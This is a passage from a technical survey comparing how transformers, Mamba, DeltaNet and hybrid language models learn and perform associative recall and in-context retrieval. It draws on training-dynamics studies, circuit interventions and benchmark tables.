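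Memorisation is a temporary plateau. For small α, the model switches to retrieval after a time proportional to 1/(α log(1/α)), which grows almost exponentially with distance. At 90% retention per step, learning to retrieve a pair 100 steps back takes about a hundred times as long as learning to retrieve one 50 steps back. The initial decay rate therefore affects whether a model has learned retrieval by the time training stops, even though it would eventually do so with unlimited training.

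Tong and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. In one test, the context held up to 512 pairs, and each of a value's eight tokens could change with probability 0.1, so memorisation alone would get 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the values completely right. Models with weak initial decay reached 100%, while those with strong initial decay stayed at the memorisation level throughout training. In a logic task where models had to find the name of the right rule in the context, stronger decay again prolonged memorisation.

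Weak decay makes recall less accurate in long contexts because irrelevant pairs accumulate in the state. Without decay, the simplified model's error is about Φ(−√(d/m)) for m irrelevant pairs and d-dimensional items. With d = 64, the error rises from 2% at m = 16 to 31% at m = 256. Strong decay removes this noise but limits retrieval to recent pairs. When the relevant pairs came last, models with stronger initial decay did better on contexts longer than those in training.

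Tong and colleagues ran a more realistic test on Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on 300 billion tokens. They rescaled the decay rate, then fine-tuned the models to call software tools listed in the prompt. Models with weaker decay chose and used tools somewhat more accurately, and less often called tools that were not on the list. The decay rate did not noticeably affect performance on longer lists, so this part of the trade-off did not appear in this test.

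The theory could help explain why RetNet, which has a fixed decay, usually memorised the labels on the picture task. It does not explain why only a narrow range of learning rates works on MQAR, since memorising does not help there.

### Checkpoints of matched language models

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared how transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models develop on ordinary text. They trained six models of each type, with 130 to 169 million parameters, on about two billion tokens, and gave models with the same random seed the same text at the same steps. At ten checkpoints, they compared the probabilities the models gave to words in new sentences with simple statistics of the training text.

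All three architectures went through the same stages in the same order. Their predictions first reflected how common each word is, then how often it follows the previous word, and then increasingly long word sequences, up to the five-word maximum tested. The timing differed somewhat, but from step 80 onward, the word probabilities of any two models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting text shapes these stages more than the architecture does.

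They did not test whether this agreement extends to recall. The sequences they counted come from the training data, so a model can learn them without copying from its context. Recurrent and attention-based models could therefore match closely on this measure and still acquire recall at different times. The closest evidence on this timing is the abrupt rise Lee and colleagues saw in most architectures trained on children's stories. They did not track the word-sequence stages, so it is unclear whether recurrent models begin to use their context at the same point in this progression as transformers.

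## Circuits inside small models trained to recall

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained seven architectures on associative recall. Training curves show when recall appears but not how the network performs it, so they replaced activations inside the trained models. They found that models with similar accuracy can bind keys to values in different places.

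### Breaking a recall and repairing it

Suppose a model reads

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1

followed by the query C, to which the answer is 3. The test has four steps.

1. Run the model on this sequence and record its activations and the probability it gives to "3".
2. Corrupt the key by replacing the first C with another token. Nothing now connects the query to "3", so the probability of "3" drops.
3. Run the corrupted sequence again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the original run. The model computes everything downstream from this mixture.
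4. Measure the probability of "3" again. If it returns to its original level, the restored activation carried the missing information.

In a two-layer model, the most informative place to do this is the boundary between the layers. There are three positions to try:

- **The value ("3").** If restoring this position brings back the answer, the first layer has copied the key's identity to the value, and the second layer uses it to find the value. An induction head works this way.
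- **The query (the last C).** If this works, the first layer has already bound the pair and retrieved the answer. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval.
- **The key (the first C).** If this works, the information has not moved yet, and the second layer does both jobs.

The models saw 32 pairs per sequence, drawn from 8,192 possible keys and values, with a single query at the end. Each architecture trained on about 100,000 sequences at widths from 16 to 256 and at several learning rates. These are the probabilities of the correct answer at width 256:

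| Architecture | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
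| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

In the four best models, one position restores the answer almost completely and the other two have almost no effect, so each model relies on a single route. Attention and Based, which reached 98.9% at width 128, bind in the first layer and retrieve in the second. Mamba and DeltaNet do both in the first layer, except for a Mamba of width 32, which did both in the second. H3 did not learn the task at any width.

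Based alternates layers of short convolution with layers of linear attention and has no softmax attention, so the two-layer mechanism does not depend on softmax. But Based's design almost forces the mechanism to span two layers, because a short filter can bind neighbouring tokens but can't retrieve a distant one. In Mamba, every layer contains both a filter and a recurrence. Part of the difference between Based and Mamba may therefore come from how their designers divided these components into layers.

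As these results predict, single-layer attention and Based models failed, while single-layer Mamba reached 96% accuracy at width 256. Two-layer Mamba reached 91%. Arora and colleagues connect Mamba's lower score to the proof that fixed-size memories have limited capacity. That explanation seems unlikely here because the 32 values contain at most 416 bits, Based also has a fixed-size memory, and single-layer Mamba did better than two-layer Mamba. Imperfect training is more plausible.

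### Binding inside a Mamba layer

An intervention between layers cannot show how Mamba binds a pair within one layer. Arora and colleagues suspected that the short convolution does the binding, and first varied its width. Mamba's default filter covers four tokens. The model learned the task with a width of two or more. With a width of one, where the filter covers only the current token, or with no filter, the probability of the correct answer stayed near zero.

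Based also failed with a long learned filter in place of its short one. A long filter can in principle also pick out the previous token, so this failure probably reflects what the model learned, not what it could represent. A short filter isn't sufficient on its own, since Hyena has one and still performed poorly.

They then repeated the corruption test inside the Mamba layer, restoring only the output of the convolution. In an induction head, the key's identity moves to the value, so if the layer worked the same way, restoring the output at "3" would bring back the answer. This happened in only one of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree. In the other nine, the information about C had moved one token further, to F, the next key.

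This location is plausible because a filter of width four covers C, 3 and F when it reaches F, so both halves of the pair are available there. Mamba builds both the key and the value it writes at a token from the same filter output. If the identity of C matters at F, the layer presumably writes the whole pair C–3 there and reads it from the state when C appears again.

However, binding at the next key can't be essential, because models with a filter of width two also learned the task, and at that position the filter covers only 3 and F. If these models bind within a single layer, they must do it at the value, as in the hashing circuit that Koren and colleagues found in simplified Mamba models.

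Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, which they define as a process with two stages: the model first moves information about the key to a later position, then uses it there to retrieve the value. In Mamba, the convolution carries out the first stage and the state-space recurrence carries out the second. The interventions support this account well, but only for models trained with a convolution. They show that these models use the convolution, but not whether the models could have learned to do without it.

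### Recall from a tree

In ordinary associative recall, the value always follows its key immediately, so a filter that looks back a fixed distance is enough. In language, the distance between related words varies. After "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", the model has to connect "chicken" with "John", and the distance between them would change if the text said "John had some chicken" or "John had decided to have chicken".

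Arora and colleagues designed a task called Associative Treecall to test this. A random grammar generates strings by repeatedly expanding symbols into short sequences, and the last symbol of each sequence is the parent of the others. In the expansion "p q t", for example, t is the parent of p and q. If q is itself replaced by a longer phrase, p and t move apart. After the string, the model sees one symbol and must name its parent. The grammar used 20 visible symbols and expansions of up to five symbols.

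Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width, although its fixed filter seems poorly suited to variable distances. Binding mostly happened in the same places as before. Attention and Based bound the pair in the first layer and retrieved it in the second, as did BaseConv, a convolutional model that had failed at ordinary recall. Mamba still did both in one layer.

Surprisingly, Mamba still learned this task without its convolution, scoring 93.4% at width 256, slightly above Based at 92.2%. Restoring the *value* position between the layers now brought back most of the lost performance. The model had learned a two-layer mechanism like that of attention. The first layer's recurrence must have carried the child's identity to the parent, since nothing else in that layer moves information between tokens.

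This result makes the failure on ordinary recall harder to explain, because the same two layers were available there and the distance to bridge was always one token. Variable distances might explain why a fixed filter is less useful on trees, but not why a recurrence can't learn to bridge the shortest distance. The size of the vocabulary may matter more. The tree task has 20 symbols, so there are few pairs to tell apart, and some are so common in the grammar that a model can improve by memorising them. This is why the model still scored well above zero when the key was corrupted. In ordinary recall, any key can go with any value, so memorising pairs brings no such partial improvement.

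### Does Mamba need its convolution?

Arora and colleagues call short convolutions necessary for associative recall in Mamba. Okpekpe and Orvieto had reached a different conclusion by removing components from one-layer models and tuning the learning rate. These are their accuracies on MQAR:

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on queries only | 2% |
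| Attention, convolution on keys only | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on values only | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without gating | 98% |
| Mamba's recurrence followed by a feedforward block | 98% |

The attention results mostly fit the idea that the filter binds the pair. A convolution on the keys can replace the previous-token head. A convolution on the queries changes which keys match but doesn't connect each stored token to its neighbour. The success with values alone is puzzling, because a query for C would match the position of C, and a filter that covers only earlier positions cannot bring the later "3" there. A filter that also covered later positions could, but otherwise the layer must solve the task in some other way.

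The Mamba results conflict directly with those of Arora and colleagues. One success is enough to show that the convolution isn't strictly necessary, while the failures might be due to training. The two studies trained their models quite differently:

| | Arora and colleagues | Okpekpe and Orvieto |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs per sequence | 32 | 4 to 64 |
| Training sequences | about 100,000 | 100,000 |
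| Passes through the data | 16 | 50 |
| Answers trained per sequence | 1 | 4 to 64 |
| Largest width | 256 | 2,048 |
| Mamba without convolution | near 0% | 98% |

Both studies used a vocabulary of 8,192, but Okpekpe and Orvieto trained their models on 20 to 320 million answers in total, compared with 1.6 million for Arora and colleagues. A route that is hard to learn may appear only with the larger amount of training.

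The learning rate may also have mattered. Arora and colleagues searched a wide range, but they trained only about 200 models per experiment across seven architectures and five widths. That is roughly six learning rates for each combination, which could easily miss the narrow range in which Mamba learns. A third difference is that Okpekpe and Orvieto describe each layer as a sequence mixer followed by a feedforward block, while Arora and colleagues' Mamba models had no feedforward blocks. Such a block might help decode a poorly organised state. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which is responsible.

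### Other routes to binding

Without a filter, each write in a single Mamba layer depends on only one token, so no write contains both C and 3. In principle, the layer could still record the pair, but only through its decay. When it reads "3", the selection gate computes a decay factor from that token and applies it to the state, which already contains what C wrote. The result depends on both tokens and their order, although the same decay also acts on everything written earlier.

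The ablation by Koren and colleagues doesn't settle the dispute. They had already removed the decay when they removed the convolution, which left a plain sum over tokens that is the same in any order.

Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, proved that a one-layer Mamba can solve MQAR without its output gate by combining the convolution with the recurrence. They also proved that it can solve the task with a recurrence that does not depend on the input, provided it keeps the convolution and the gate. Both constructions use the convolution, but the proofs do not show that it is necessary.

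Their experiments suggest that the bare recurrence has trouble using order. They trained it, without convolution or gate, to return the fifth token of a 50-token sequence, and it was right 8% of the time. When they added each token's position to the input, it was always right. The recurrence could thus keep one token and ignore the rest, but only when the input marked which token to keep. Counting to five is a different problem from binding neighbouring tokens, so this is only weak evidence against the decay route.

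*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* tested the convolution in one-layer models with equally large states. With 32 pairs and the same learning rate throughout, adding a convolution raised the recall of Gated DeltaNet from 0.52 to 0.98 and that of a Mamba-2 implementation from 0.15 to 0.59. Tuning then changed the picture for one of them:

| Model without convolution | Standard learning rate | Best learning rate |
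|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Most of Gated DeltaNet's apparent need for a convolution came from poor tuning. The delta rule may make binding easier because each write depends on what the state already contains. Tuning hardly helped Mamba-2. These results partly support each side, but neither transfers directly to the original Mamba. Mamba-2 applies one decay factor to a whole head, which gives it less freedom than the original to record order through decay. The implementation also learned less well than the official one, and the search covered only three learning rates.

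The task may also have exaggerated the filter's importance. The models had to fill in a blank after the queried key, while in the other experiments they answered at the key itself. At the blank, a layer without a convolution lacks access to the key it should look up. The filter therefore helps with identifying the queried key as well as with the binding, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

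Mamba normally learns to bind with its convolution when it has one, and it learns recall much less reliably without one, but the evidence as a whole does not show that the convolution is necessary. Okpekpe and Orvieto measured only the accuracy of their convolution-free model. An interchange intervention could show whether that model binds through decay.

### A function or a circuit

Arora and colleagues first report that most recurrent models do not solve recall by induction, and later that Mamba does. Both statements are correct because they first use "induction" to mean binding in one layer and retrieving in the next, but after looking inside the Mamba layer, they use it to mean binding followed by retrieval, wherever the two take place.

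The ambiguity predates the work on recurrent models. Olsson and colleagues admit that the original description of induction heads was vague and covered behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They chose to define induction heads by behaviour, partly because weights are much harder to analyse in large models. But their definition still refers to what a head attends to, so it can't be applied to Mamba without changes.

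A separate name for the two-layer circuit is useful because models that rely on it should fail with a single layer. Someone who knew only that attention, Based and Mamba all "perform induction" would not expect Mamba to be the only one that succeeds with one layer.

The broader meaning is also useful because it captures what attention, Based and Mamba have in common. But any model that recalls random pairs must connect keys with values somehow, so if every such connection counts as induction, the word means no more than success at the task. A claim of induction is informative only if it identifies a separate binding step that an experiment could fail to find. The claim meets this standard for Mamba with a convolution. For DeltaNet, the published interventions show only that the first layer does everything, so it may or may not have a separate binding step.

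It therefore seems best to reserve "induction head" for attention and to use "induction-like mechanism" for models where researchers have located the binding. Even then, the term needs some flexibility, because the two tokens don't have to be neighbours in the tree task, and most of the Mamba models combine the pair at a third token.

Neither name should imply a better solution. Arora and colleagues introduced their tests partly to check whether a model had learned recall robustly, and they took induction as the sign that it had. They trained models on 80% of the possible query–answer pairs in the tree task and tested them on the rest. Attention's accuracy at width 256 fell from 96% to 68%. Mamba seemed to rely more on memorised pairs than the other architectures, but its one-layer mechanism also had some success on new ones. BaseConv had learned the two-layer mechanism on familiar pairs,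 but used it much less on new ones and hardly generalised.

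## Few-shot learning and retrieval in pretrained language models

A model pretrained on ordinary text can lower its loss in many ways besides recall, so it may have a low average loss even if its recall is weak.

### Recall in ordinary text

In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues measured the effect of this weakness by pretraining 17 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on the same text. To find where the performance of gated-convolution models and transformers differed, they singled out tokens that complete a pair from earlier in the same passage. For example, if "Tim Rice" has already appeared, "Rice" counts when it follows a later "Tim". A model can complete common pairs such as "of the" without looking back, so they excluded pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data. The remaining tokens made up 6.4% of the text.

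On average, these tokens accounted for 82% of the gap in prediction loss. The table gives perplexities for models with about 360 million parameters, where lower is better:

| Model | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV did slightly better than attention on tokens other than repeated rare pairs. Greater size did not remove the weakness on those pairs, where a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 and a Hyena model twenty times larger had 3.43.

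Arora and colleagues found more direct evidence that recall caused the gap. They added attention to fewer than 10% of a convolutional model's layers, only at the positions of repeated pairs, and the model then predicted the text better than the transformer. The 82% figure is now mainly of historical interest because the main comparison did not include Mamba or delta-rule models.

### Few-shot learning after equal training

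In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) compared architectures at a larger scale. They trained models with about 8 billion parameters on the same data, in separate runs of 1.1 trillion and 3.5 trillion tokens. On five standard tests of common sense and school science, the recurrent models did at least as well as the transformer. After 1.1 trillion tokens, the average scores were 67.9% for the transformer, 68.1% for Mamba and 68.6% for Mamba-2. After 3.5 trillion, Mamba-2 averaged 70.6% and the transformer 68.1%.

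The results were different on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The model must answer each question with the letter of one of four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. In the five-shot version, the prompt begins with five solved questions.

| Model | 1.1 trillion tokens, no examples | 1.1 trillion, five examples | 3.5 trillion, no examples | 3.5 trillion, five examples |
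|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 38.3% | 46.3% | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Mamba | 28.6% | 28.0% | not trained | not trained |
| Mamba-2 | 28.9% | 29.2% | 47.3% | 48.7% |
| Hybrid | not reported | not reported | 51.5% | 53.6% |

After the shorter training, the examples raised the transformer's score by 8 points but barely helped the recurrent models. The recurrent models did have the relevant knowledge, though. When Waleffe and colleagues left out the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the full answers, all three models scored between 37% and 38% without examples. In this format, five examples added only 2 points even for the transformer, so its larger gain with lettered options came mostly from learning how to answer. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that recurrent models have trouble matching an answer to its letter.

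With longer training, Mamba-2 almost caught up, so much of its deficit came from learning more slowly. The longer runs also used a higher learning rate and larger batches, which may have contributed. Even after this training, the examples raised Mamba-2's score by only 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 for the transformer. The hybrid had the highest scores but gained only 2.1 points from the examples, so a high five-shot score alone is not evidence of strong in-context learning.

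*Jamba* (2024) compares a transformer, a Mamba model and a hybrid of the two, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 250 billion tokens. The transformer and Mamba had almost the same average score on standard benchmarks. On film reviews, which the model had to label "Positive" or "Negative", the transformer scored 84.1, the hybrid 90.9 and Mamba 48.8. Mamba often ignored the required labels and answered "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10". Some of these answers describe the review correctly, so the low score partly reflects a failure to follow the format. The hybrid followed the format, although only one in eight of its layers used attention.

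The developers of Jamba conjectured that Mamba has difficulty learning in context because it lacks attention. The later MMLU results suggest that longer training might have reduced the problem, since their Mamba model was trained on 250 billion tokens and Mamba-2 still failed at the lettered format after more than four times as many.

"Jamba: A Hybrid Transformer-Mamba Language Model" also tests the much larger released version of Jamba on four classification tasks with 50 to 150 labels, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens filled with examples. The model did better than Mixtral, a transformer with a similar number of active parameters, on two tasks and roughly matched it on the other two. Hybrids can thus use very long few-shot prompts. However, the two models had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

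### Looking up a phone number

Waleffe and colleagues also used the phonebook test, in which the model reads a list of names and numbers, sees two example questions with answers, and must then give the number for another name. The transformer was almost always right for phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. Longer training did not solve the problem for Mamba-2, although it had on MMLU. The wrong numbers usually had several correct digits in the right places, so the models had kept an approximate record of the list.

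The size of the state does not explain these mistakes. Mamba-2's 56 layers each store 8,192 × 128 numbers, about 59 million in total. At 16 bits each, these take up more than ten thousand times as many bits as 4,096 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, which need about 74,000. The recurrent models also made some mistakes, though fewer, when the prompt named the person before the phone book and they had little to remember. The models therefore seem to have learned a poor procedure for this task from ordinary text. Waleffe and colleagues expect fine-tuning on the task to help.

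Adding a few attention layers removed the problem. The hybrid model had 24 Mamba-2 layers, four attention layers and 28 feedforward layers. After further training on long sequences, it answered perfectly from phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. The hybrid also beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. Three tests that required information from several documents remained difficult for the long-context hybrids.

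### Newer recurrent models

The update rules have since improved, but the gap in retrieval remains. Lahoti and colleagues trained Mamba-3 and a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The basic version of Mamba-3 had a slightly higher average than the transformer on standard language tests, 56.4% against 55.4%. They then tested recall on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, using FDA (facts from regulatory documents), SWDE (facts from web pages) and four sets of questions:

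| Test | Transformer | Mamba-3 | Mamba-3 with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 58.4 | 23.4 | 65.9 |
| SWDE | 48.9 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| SQuAD | 46.6 | 40.1 | 47.0 |
| Natural Questions | 31.7 | 26.5 | 33.4 |
| TriviaQA | 67.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| DROP | 26.4 | 27.4 | 27.0 |

Mamba-3 was furthest behind when it had to extract one detail from a document full of similar details. It came close on TriviaQA, probably because a model can answer many trivia questions from what it learned in training. The version with attention had one attention layer for every five recurrent layers.

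*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) introduces a delta-rule layer with separate gates for erasing and writing, and compares it with other recurrent layers that have a state of the same size. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Mamba-2 averaged 26.8 on the same six recall tests and Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 29.9. The transformer averaged 38.1, so the better update rule closed about a quarter of the gap between Mamba-2 and the transformer.

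Retrieval also depends on the length of the stored fact. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) reports tests in which models with 340 million parameters had to find a short "needle" of information in about 1,000 tokens of other text. Gated DeltaNet found 99.6% of words, 38.4% of seven-digit numbers and 0.4% of 128-bit identifiers, while softmax attention found at least 93% of each. A larger Gated DeltaNet, with 1.3 billion parameters and more training, found 89.8% of the 128-bit identifiers at the same context length.

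### Hybrids with a limited window

According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), current hybrids either contain a few layers of full attention or keep memory use constant by limiting attention to a window of recent tokens.

The hybrids in *Gated DeltaNet-2* used a window of 2,000 tokens. The best of them averaged 42.3 on the six recall tests, above the transformer. But those inputs were also at most 2,000 tokens long, so the window covered all of them. On longer inputs, hybrids did much worse than recurrent models on the easiest needle test:

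| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 with windowed attention | 100% | 55.2% | 27.4% |
| Transformer | 100% | 51.2% | 0% |

The window covers half of a 4,000-token input and a quarter of an 8,000-token one. The hybrid's scores are close to those fractions, as expected if it found the needle only inside the window. Its recurrent layers seem to have learned less long-range retrieval than the same layers trained without attention, even though the hybrid was trained on 4,000-token sequences. The transformer's scores also fell, so a short window cannot be the only reason for failure at these lengths.

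Hybrids with full attention have done better on long inputs. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention. Their hybrid scored 84.3 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests. A model with full attention in every layer scored 81.3, and a hybrid based on Gated DeltaNet scored 80.5. All three models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe.

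*DASC* (2026) includes a more detailed test of the released Kimi Linear model at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. With 30 examples per test and length, the model always found the needle when there was only one, and always picked the right one among several with different keys. But it scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on one of the two question-answering tests, so accurate lookup does not guarantee that a model can use what it finds.

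### How much attention current models keep

Many recent designs keep more attention than the first large hybrids. Raschka's *hybrid attention* gives the ratio for Qwen3-Next. SGLang, which develops software for running language models, gives the layer counts for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another recent hybrid that uses Kimi Delta Attention.

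| Model | Recurrent layers per full-attention layer |
|---|---|
| Jamba (2024) | 7 |
| Hybrid of Waleffe and colleagues (2024) | 6 |
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | 3 |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | 3 |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B (2026) | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.9 (69 to 24) |

Developers keep full-attention layers mainly for retrieval. Zhang and colleagues call long-context retrieval the primary bottleneck of pure linear attention, and Lahoti and colleagues expect recurrent layers to appear mostly in hybrids for the same reason. Using fewer full-attention layers saves memory. SGLang estimates that Kimi K3 stores 27 kilobytes per token of context, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used full attention.

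The best ratio of recurrent to attention layers is less certain. In small versions of Kimi Linear, perplexity on held-out text was 5.65 with three recurrent layers per attention layer, 5.70 with seven, 5.82 with fifteen, and 5.77 with attention alone. In the Jamba experiments, ratios of three to one and seven to one performed almost identically. These tests used prediction loss and standard benchmarks, so they don't show how much attention a model needs for retrieval.

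Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, converted pretrained Qwen3 transformers into hybrids of attention and recurrent layers. They trained a recurrent substitute for each attention layer, then swapped in one substitute at a time and measured how much recall and common-sense reasoning declined. They kept attention in the quarter of layers where the swap hurt recall most relative to reasoning. The hybrids performed about as well as the original transformers after only 2.3 billion tokens of further training.

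The recurrent layers still affect what a hybrid can do. *Gated DeltaNet-2* also compares hybrids with 31.6 billion parameters that differ only in their recurrent layers. Replacing Mamba-2 with Gated DeltaNet-2 raised the average score on tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense from 60.1 to 62.7. Retrieval may depend less on these layers. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) reports that halving the recurrent state hurt long-context retrieval in a pure Gated DeltaNet model but not in Qwen3.5 9B, a hybrid.

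### Comparing results from different studies

Scores from different studies are hard to compare even when model size and the number of training tokens nearly match. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) reports the same six recall tests for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. These are the averages from three studies:

| Study | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
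| Lahoti and colleagues | 46.6 | 35.8 | 35.2 |
| *Integral DeltaNet* | 45.6 | 34.7 | 28.6 |
| *Gated DeltaNet-2* | 38.1 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

Gated DeltaNet's score varies by almost 8 points across the three studies, more than most of the improvements reported for new recurrent designs, but the gap between it and the transformer is always 10 to 11 points. The gap between recurrent models and transformers is therefore much better established than the ranking of recurrent models. *Dual DeltaNet* (2026) reports that Kimi Delta Attention beat Gated DeltaNet-2 on needle tests by 38.1% to 26.9%, while *Gated DeltaNet-2* reports the opposite order on most such tests. The models in *Dual DeltaNet* had only 130 million parameters and were trained on only 5 billion tokens, so the ranking may depend on scale.

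Small design choices can also change the results. Lahoti and colleagues added one normalisation step to their Mamba-3 hybrid and tested it on inputs of 4,096 tokens, twice the training length. Its score rose from 36% to 100% on the easiest needle test but fell from 65.9 to 52.4 on FDA. Using the same learning rates for every architecture may also favour the transformer. Waleffe and colleagues did this after small tests suggested it was reasonable, but Okpekpe and Orvieto later found that Mamba learned recall only within a narrow range of learning rates.

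The newer recall scores are limited evidence of few-shot learning because of their prompt format. Lahoti and colleagues rewrote the questions so that the answer was the natural continuation of the text. This format suits models without instruction training and isolates retrieval, but the model no longer has to infer an answer format from examples, the skill that Mamba lacked in the Jamba experiments.

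## Circuits inside pretrained language models

Recurrent models scored poorly on the multiple-choice exam MMLU even when they knew the answers, and Waleffe and colleagues suspected that the models had trouble matching an answer to its letter. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced this difficulty to a few heads. The paper studied one transformer, Llama-3.1-8B, and two recurrent models, Falcon-Mamba-7B (original Mamba layers) and Llamba-8B (Mamba-2 layers). The recurrent models have no attention heads, but their recurrences also amount to tables of weights between tokens, and Bick and colleagues treat each table as a head.

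### Gathering and aggregating

Suppose a question asks for the largest planet and lists four options on separate lines, the second being "B. Jupiter". According to Bick and colleagues, all three models answer in two stages.

1. A *gather head* condenses each option into its last token, the line break. The line break after "B. Jupiter" then carries both the letter and the planet.
2. In a later layer, an *aggregate head* at the end of the prompt gives most of its weight to the line break of the correct option. It copies the summary stored there, which raises the score of "B".

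The mechanism is related to induction but is not an example of it. As in an induction head, one component binds two pieces of information and a later one looks up the result. However, the binding covers a whole segment instead of two neighbouring tokens, and the prompt contains no repeated pattern to continue.

To find these heads, Bick and colleagues removed Llama's layers one at a time, starting from the end. Scores on knowledge tests fell steadily, but the MMLU score hardly changed until they removed layer 17 of 32, when it fell sharply. They kept the model through layer 17, then disabled every head in the last two remaining layers except those that MMLU depended on. For Llama, this left one gather head and one aggregate head. Llamba needed one gather head and two aggregate heads, and Falcon-Mamba needed four channels, out of thousands, for each role.

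| Heads kept in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Removing either head from the pruned Llama reduced it to guessing among four options. Its score on knowledge tests stayed at 39%, so the heads supplied the letter of the answer, not the facts. Bick and colleagues say the recurrent models collapse in the same way, but these models still scored 36% to 42% with one of the two stages missing, so part of their retrieval must use another mechanism.

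The fall from 66% to 25% also exaggerates how much the unpruned Llama depends on one head, because the pruning had already removed any heads that could replace it. Bick and colleagues gave the unpruned model a list of 20 words with a number for each and asked for one of the numbers. Accuracy was 85.6% with all heads, 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

A second test checked whether the heads work as described. Bick and colleagues blocked most of the weights between tokens, so that gather heads could only move information within an option to its last token, and aggregate heads could only read those last tokens. They report that all three pruned and masked models matched the MMLU scores of the unmodified models. That claim seems too strong for Falcon-Mamba, whose pruned version reached only 86% of the full model's score, but the test shows that the two permitted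 operations are enough for most of the task.

### Blurred patterns in Mamba models

In Llama, an aggregate head puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens. In the Mamba models, the weights also spread to neighbouring tokens, and gather heads pick up text from outside their segment. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent state, whose gradual changes make sharp boundaries difficult.

They also ranked heads by their importance for the word-list task and disabled the most important ones in the complete models. These are the resulting MMLU scores:

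| Heads disabled | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Llamba-3B | Zamba2-7B (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 60.7% | 52.5% | 65.1% |
| 10 | 61.9% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 63.0% |
| 20 | 38.1% | 59.0% | 41.3% | 57.3% |
| 30 | 38.7% | 58.1% | 41.2% | 54.0% |

Bick and colleagues conclude that recurrent models spread retrieval over many weak heads. The larger Llamba fits this account, but removing the first ten heads in the ranking cut the smaller one's score by a fifth. The ranking is also inconsistent with the paper's text. The text names two heads in layer 17 as Llama's strongest, but neither is in the published list of the model's 50 most important heads.

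Disabling the same heads also lowers performance outside MMLU. With 30 disabled, Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 27.3% to 7.8%, while its average on knowledge tests fell only from 68.5% to 64.4%. The size of the drop also depended on the question format. On a set of science questions, disabling 20 heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 54.9% to 47.3% when the test compared the probabilities of full answers, but from 84.3% to 49.3% when the model had to answer in a conversation.

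Bick and colleagues located the weakness of the recurrent layers more precisely with a replacement experiment. They trained a Mamba-2 substitute for each Llama layer separately, to reproduce that layer's output, and assembled the substitutes into a model. It scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. When they restored the original layers one at a time, most changed the MMLU score little or lowered it, but layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only one aggregate head from that layer raised it to 44%.

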